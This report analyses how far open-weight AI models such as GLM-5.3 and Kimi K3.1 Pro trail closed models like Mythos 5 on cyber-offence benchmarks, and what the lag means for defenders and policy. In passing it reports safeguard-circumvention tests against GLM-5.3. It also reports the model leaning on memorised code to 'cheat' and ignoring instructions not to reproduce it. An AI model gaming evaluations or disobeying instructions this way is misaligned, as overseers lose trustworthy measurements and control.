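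Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, on 9 June 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on simulated cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's cyber skill and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* includes Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5.

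| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 passed Mythos 5 after 66 days (2.2 months), but this figure understates the delay. Mythos Preview had already scored 83.1% in April, and Mythos 5 improved on that by less than one point. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, which means that the remaining differences in score are weak evidence of differences in skill. Measured from Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 took 4.2 months to reach a similar score.

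On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos 5. It scored about three points below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which was 4.2 months old at the time. The test set-up could account for a difference this small, so GLM-5.3 may have roughly matched Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed just over half as many tasks as Mythos 5.

Comparing the same two models therefore gives a lag of about two months on one test and more than four months on another, where the gap has not yet closed. ExploitBench is the better measure of exploit-building ability because scores on it still had room to rise.

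Z.ai ran these tests itself and has an interest in good scores, but it also published two results that put its model far behind. That makes the comparison more credible than if it had published only the CyberGym score. Z.ai's public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it says it found in 269 open-source projects is harder to interpret, because the number found, like the surge after Mythos Preview, depends on how much computing and human checking went into the search.

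### Outside verdicts on GLM-5.3

Evaluators outside Z.ai agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. That fits Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, about two and a half times what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

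The assessments differ more on how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models. Anthropic's was the strongest. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview on those tests without fully matching it. By that account, the lag was at least 4.2 months between the two models' announcements, or about 4.7 months from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

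The Cyber ECI implies a longer delay, of six to seven months. That would put GLM-5.3 below both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were each less than five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic looked at the skill Mythos Preview was best known for, while the index also covers practice challenges and simulated networks.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial stake in the comparison. Its report stresses that the Chinese model's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts to get around them, while the same attempts failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has less reason to exaggerate a rival's capabilities, although a capable rival without strong safeguards supports its case for restricting such models.

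Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

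Developers of closed models report the average share of complete runs on Irregular's benchmark, which was 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. If GLM-5.3 was tested on the same scenarios, it could have scored at most 23%, and only by succeeding on every attempt at the three scenarios it completed. It would then be behind Mythos Preview but might be ahead of Opus 4.8.

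Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That implies a lag of about eight months for a first success on this kind of attack, or less if an earlier open-weight model had completed one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish results from Irregular's benchmark, so the company depends on good relations with GLM-5.3's competitors.

Irregular also found that tests of finding vulnerabilities may be unreliable because models can remember code from training. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so it is unclear whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code after Irregular had told it not to.

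### Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current software instead of a benchmark. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined whether the model could use that code to build an attack before the update reached users.

GLM-5.3 succeeded on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model failed on Google Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

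The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Including early trials and building a realistic offline copy of the environment, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or over $16,000 for each of six successes. A newcomer's first success would probably cost more than $1,000, and later ones would cost less than that average.

The experiment shows that GLM-5.3's exploit-building skill carries over from benchmarks to at least one widely used product. It doesn't measure the lag between closed and open-weight models, because Epoch AI did not run closed models under the same conditions. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the attacks on the newest versions relied on, so the same approach should now be harder. Anthropic has shown Mythos doing related work on Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch AI had not tested whether open-weight models could do that.

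### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%.

That 33% is close to the 32.2% that AISI and CAISI measured for K3 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If so, K3.1 Pro passed Mythos 5's 78.0% even after the removal, and the lag behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench lasted 148 days (4.9 months). Ament and colleagues, who wrote before the weights came out, also thought Moonshot's early data suggested that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

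Moonshot's figures benefit the company by making it look responsible and its model look highly capable. An independent test of the released weights, run in the same way as the earlier tests of K3, would show whether the jump from 33% to 81% is real. It could also show how much of the removed skill other people can restore with further training, which Moonshot's pre-release score cannot show.

### Which skills open-weight models have matched

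The table applies the threshold method to the results that allow it. For lags that end with GLM-5.3, the end date is the model's announcement, so the lag is about two weeks longer for anyone who needed the weights.

| Level | First known closed model | First known open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks, at the level of February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
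| 83% on CyberGym | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 4.2 |
| 54% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 4.2 |
| First success on Irregular's multi-stage attacks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | about 8 |
| 78% on ExploitBench | Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | possibly Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 4.9 if Moonshot used this test |
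| 247 ExploitGym tasks in six hours | Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | none known | 5.9 by 5 December, unfinished |

Open-weight models have clearly matched the closed models of early 2026 on short tasks, and they have matched Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws. At building exploits, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro may have surpassed it. Both ExploitBench lags depend on scores that the Chinese companies reported themselves.

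Reliability on long attacks is the clearest remaining gap. K3 completed AISI's network once in ten runs, and GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios. These tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Only Epoch AI's browser experiment used software that people were running, and GLM-5.3 succeeded against one product but failed against the other.

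## What the other domains imply for cyber

Since late 2024, open-weight models have typically taken about four months to match a closed model in coding and mathematics. Adjusted for the ways cyber differs, the lag is roughly 4.5 to 13 months on the hardest cyber tests. On that basis, an open-weight model should match Claude Mythos 5 on those tests by about July 2027, and possibly much sooner.

Researchers have measured some cyber lags directly, but none of the finished lags covers the newest models' hardest tests, so the longer record in other domains still helps. Using it rests on four assumptions:

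1. Analysts measured the past lags well enough.
2. The forces that help followers catch up are similar in cyber.
3. Those forces will continue.
4. A model that matches a score also matches the skill in real use.

### How reliable the past lags are

SemiAnalysis warns against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its time. The lag on a 2022 mathematics exam may be a poor guide to the lag for agents that work for hours.

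An analyst can avoid much of this problem by using many benchmarks and dropping the older lags. Nineteen threshold lags in coding, mathematics and image generation began in or after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. They are not all independent, since DeepSeek R1 alone ended three of them. Lags measured on public tests are also about four months shorter than those measured on private tests. The record therefore supports only a range several months wide.

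### How cyber compares with the other domains

The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Images | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer check the answer? | Yes, by running tests | Yes for final answers and formal proofs | Rarely, since most tests measure preference | Yes for a single exploit, less so for staying hidden from defenders |
| Public training data | Plentiful | Plentiful for contests, scarce for research | Plentiful captioned images | Many known flaws and fixes, few records of whole attacks |
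| Computing per hard task | 27 million tokens for a long job | Up to 1 million tokens on FrontierMath | Low, since a 7-billion-parameter model leads the open ones | Up to 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack |
| Commercial demand | Very high | Mostly prestige | Broad | Growing, mainly from defenders |
| Access to the leader's outputs | Best models on sale | Best research models kept internal | Best models on sale | Strongest models limited to partners, others restricted by safeguards |

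Of the three domains, coding is the most similar to cyber. In both, the model reads and writes software, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Image generation is the least similar because its results depend on voters' tastes.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence against treating cyber as a branch of coding. In July 2026 it was close to the frontier in coding but far behind it at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if Moonshot trained K3 to code partly on closed models' answers, because the versions on sale have safeguards that limit help with attacks.

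GLM-5.3 shows, however, that a follower can improve quickly once it trains for cyber. Skill at coding therefore does not by itself make a model good at building exploits, but the same training methods work for both. The lag in cyber depends partly on whether followers choose to train for it, and they have more reason to hesitate than in coding.

### Whether followers will keep catching up

Four developments could slow the spread of cyber skills more than it slowed in other domains.

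**Withheld models.** Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected users. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that the US government also barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models at one point. But withholding one model does little to limit access if a rival sells a similar one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that OpenAI's more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

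**Staged releases.** Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for security checks. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Moonshot waited 12 days before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety may not be the only motive. Florian Brand, Lambert's podcast co-host, observes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) that developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before publishing the weights, which also delays competition from other hosts. So far, these delays are short compared with the time frontier capabilities take to reach cheap models.

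**Removal of skills.** AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive skills before release. Doing this could matter more than a delay, because it is harder for others to restore a skill that a model never learned than to remove a refusal. But Moonshot's cut was small, and every leading open-weight developer would have to reduce these skills too, since a single developer that did not would end the lag for everyone.

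In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. American rules could keep these models out of American companies, but they would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights for the rest of the world. A Chinese ban on releasing cyber-capable weights would be far more effective, and would make the past record in other domains a poor guide to cyber.

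AISI cautions that the four-month lag it reports on short tasks does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the large recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which partly answers that doubt. Followers have not slowed down in general either, since on Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. Amazon's Ergo was much further behind, so the outlook depends heavily on a few Chinese companies.

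### Whether scores carry over to real attacks

A commentator quoted by SC Magazine UK warns that a model can be good at detecting vulnerabilities and still struggle to confirm them or complete the stages of a real attack. Unlike a real network, the simulated one in the British and American tests also contains a deliberate path to the goal. K3 succeeded there once, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems after someone has given it a way in.

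These weaknesses affect closed models too. If a test overstates the ability of both kinds of model equally, the measured lag may still be right. The lag comes out too short only if the test overstates the ability of the models catching up by more, as public coding tests do. In Epoch AI's browser experiment, GLM-5.3's skill carried over to Firefox but not to Chrome.

Scores can also understate how dangerous a model is, because real attackers pick easy targets. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case, documented by OALABS Research, in which one hacker with limited skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. GLM-5.2 has since roughly matched both models in tests by AISI and CAISI. For this kind of crime, the lag had therefore ended by June 2026, regardless of scores on harder tests.

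### An estimate for Claude Mythos 5

The target is the 247 ExploitGym tasks that Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, completed in six hours. An open-weight model of any size matches this if it completes at least as many tasks under the same conditions.

The 19 lags from other domains are the starting point. For five of the mathematics lags, only a minimum is known. Four of these are for research results that no open-weight model is known to have matched, and the fifth, on FrontierMath, has an uncertain starting date.

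| Domain | Finished lags, in months | Lags with only a known minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.2, 2.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 5.7, 8.4 | none | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 3.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 2.0, 3.1, 4.1, 4.6, 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Image generation | 9, 12, 15 | 10 | 12 |
| All three | 13 lags | 6 lags | 5.7 |

The medians use the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for unfinished lags. The overall median of 5.7 months is fragile. Ignoring the unfinished lags would lower it to 4.3 months, as would leaving out just the Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's August results. The middle half of all 19 lags runs from 3.2 to 12 months.

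Cyber answers are mostly checkable, like those in coding and mathematics, so the estimate for cyber excludes the image-generation lags. The median lag for coding and mathematics together is 4.3 months, and the middle half of the lags range from 3.0 to 5.7 months. The next table adjusts these three figures for cyber.

| Adjustment, in months | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and mathematics | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
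| Longer, harder tasks | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Less access to the leader's outputs | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Delay before the weights come out | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Deliberate removal of skills | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | **4.5** | **7.8** | **13.2** |

- **Longer tasks:** In coding, SemiAnalysis found lags of five to six months on demanding agent work, about three months more than on the SWE-bench tests. The full three months appear only in the long case, because the starting figures already include METR's longer tasks.
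- **Access:** Withholding a model made no visible difference in the few comparisons available, so the short case adds nothing. The long case adds two months because safeguards also limit what followers can learn about attacks from the models on sale.
- **Removal:** If one developer removes the skill, users have to wait for another developer or a later model. Z.ai's last two releases were two months apart.
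- **Data and demand:** Records of whole attacks are scarce, which should lengthen the lag, but followers now train specifically for cyber, which should shorten it. Neither effect has a good estimate, so the table leaves both out.

The three totals give dates of 24 October 2026, early February 2027 and mid-July 2027. The first has passed, and no open-weight model was known to have matched the ExploitGym result by 5 December, 5.9 months after Mythos 5's release. That leaves a range of December 2026 to July 2027. Because the shortest lags are no longer possible, the best single guess is around March 2027, a little later than the middle case.

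One important exception is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has no known ExploitGym score but may already have passed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. If it could also complete 247 ExploitGym tasks, the lag ended on 4 November after 4.9 months, close to the short case.

The estimate fits the measured cyber lags fairly well. AISI found a lag of almost seven months on its simulated network, and Irregular's multi-stage attacks imply about eight months, both near the estimate's middle case of 7.8. Barry found six to seven months on the Cyber ECI. Lags on short tasks and on reproducing known flaws were about four months, which is reasonable because the adjustment for long tasks does not apply to them. This agreement is weak support for the estimate because anyone choosing the adjustments today already knows the cyber results.

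Epoch AI's cyber trend gives a later date. On that trend, frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level only around November 2026. If open-weight models trail the trend by six and a half months, they would match Mythos Preview in late May 2027, and Mythos 5 somewhat later. Because Epoch AI is uncertain how far Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend, the date for matching it ranges from January to November 2027. However, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, so this method probably underestimates how quickly open-weight models are progressing in exploit building.

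Most predictions by people in the industry are earlier. In June 2026, Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would reach "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 has nearly reached the level of Mythos Preview. Also in June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put America's overall lead over China at six to nine months. If that estimate holds for Mythos 5, a Chinese model would match it between December 2026 and March 2027.

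### Private tests and home computers

The estimate changes considerably if only private benchmarks count, because open-weight models have been 8 to 10 months behind on those. These benchmarks already include long and unfamiliar tasks, so the estimate needs no further adjustment for task length. With the other adjustments, the lag is 8.5 months in the short case, 10.5 in the middle case and 14.5 in the long case. An open-weight model would then match Mythos 5 between late February and late August 2027, with late April as the middle case.

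This is probably the better forecast for unfamiliar targets. A follower can train on tasks that resemble a well-known public test, but software and networks differ from one victim to the next.

The wait is much longer if "cheap" means a model that runs on one consumer graphics card. Ahmad Osman's forecast for GLM-5.2 implies that about 18 months pass between a very large open-weight model and an equally capable one that fits on such a card. Adding 18 months gives August 2028 in the middle case and January 2029 in the long case. If small models instead stay within a year of the frontier, as they did on question-answering tests in 2025, the date could be as early as June 2027, though that pace is unproven for long agent tasks.

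The middle date is a little over two years after Mythos 5's release, in line with Toner's estimate of a couple of years.

Serious attackers don't need to wait for a model that fits on a gaming card, because they can run a larger one once its weights are released. Saxe notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 runs privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Even at the price of the older H100, eight chips would cost at least $200,000, which a state or a successful criminal group could afford but a hobbyist could not.

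### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before the same capabilities spread without safeguards. The clearest example of defenders using this window is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 4.7 months after the project began.

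Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asked how much people could repair with months of private access, and what would never get fixed. A browser maker can send an update to most users within weeks, but a hospital or water company may depend on equipment that it cannot easily update. An eight-month window is therefore far more useful to the browser maker.

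Besides fixing bugs, Toner proposes using an "adaptation buffer" to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build the best models into defensive tools, and plan for recovery from major attacks. She thinks the buffer could be lengthened by modest restrictions that delay wide access and by better forecasts that let preparation begin before a skill appears. She does not promise that the buffer will be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

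*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. On that view, the problem depends on both the length of the lag and how fast institutions can change.

Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos 5-level model on a desktop computer. His case against restricting models is strong for routine hacking, as the 14 companies show. It is weaker for advanced exploit building, where open-weight models were still far behind when he wrote in June 2026. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders several extra months for that skill, and his desktop scenario is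 probably still a year or two away.

The Stimson Center opposes restrictions for a different reason, arguing that they do more harm than good in the long run because they concentrate power and push other countries toward Chinese models. Restrictions can also hurt defenders directly. Axios reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, the AI company Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. This is a good argument for giving more defenders access during the window, but not much of one for including attackers.

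Saxe thinks the lag is the wrong thing to watch. Attackers who use a closed model leave logs with its developer, which can expose their methods and targets. A capable open-weight model removes that risk, and Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 was the first one good enough for long-running agent work. It only had to reach roughly the level of Opus 4.5, not match Mythos. He adds that no single task, such as finding new flaws, holds most criminals back. They could gain more from automating fraud and the routine work of moving through a victim's network.

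There is little public evidence so far on how much harm the spread of these skills has done. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight from April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a costly overhaul of the world's software. The disclosures do not establish how much harm was done, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them. A count of successful attacks that relied on open-weight models would be better evidence, but it is hard to compile because attackers who run a model privately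 leave no logs with a developer.
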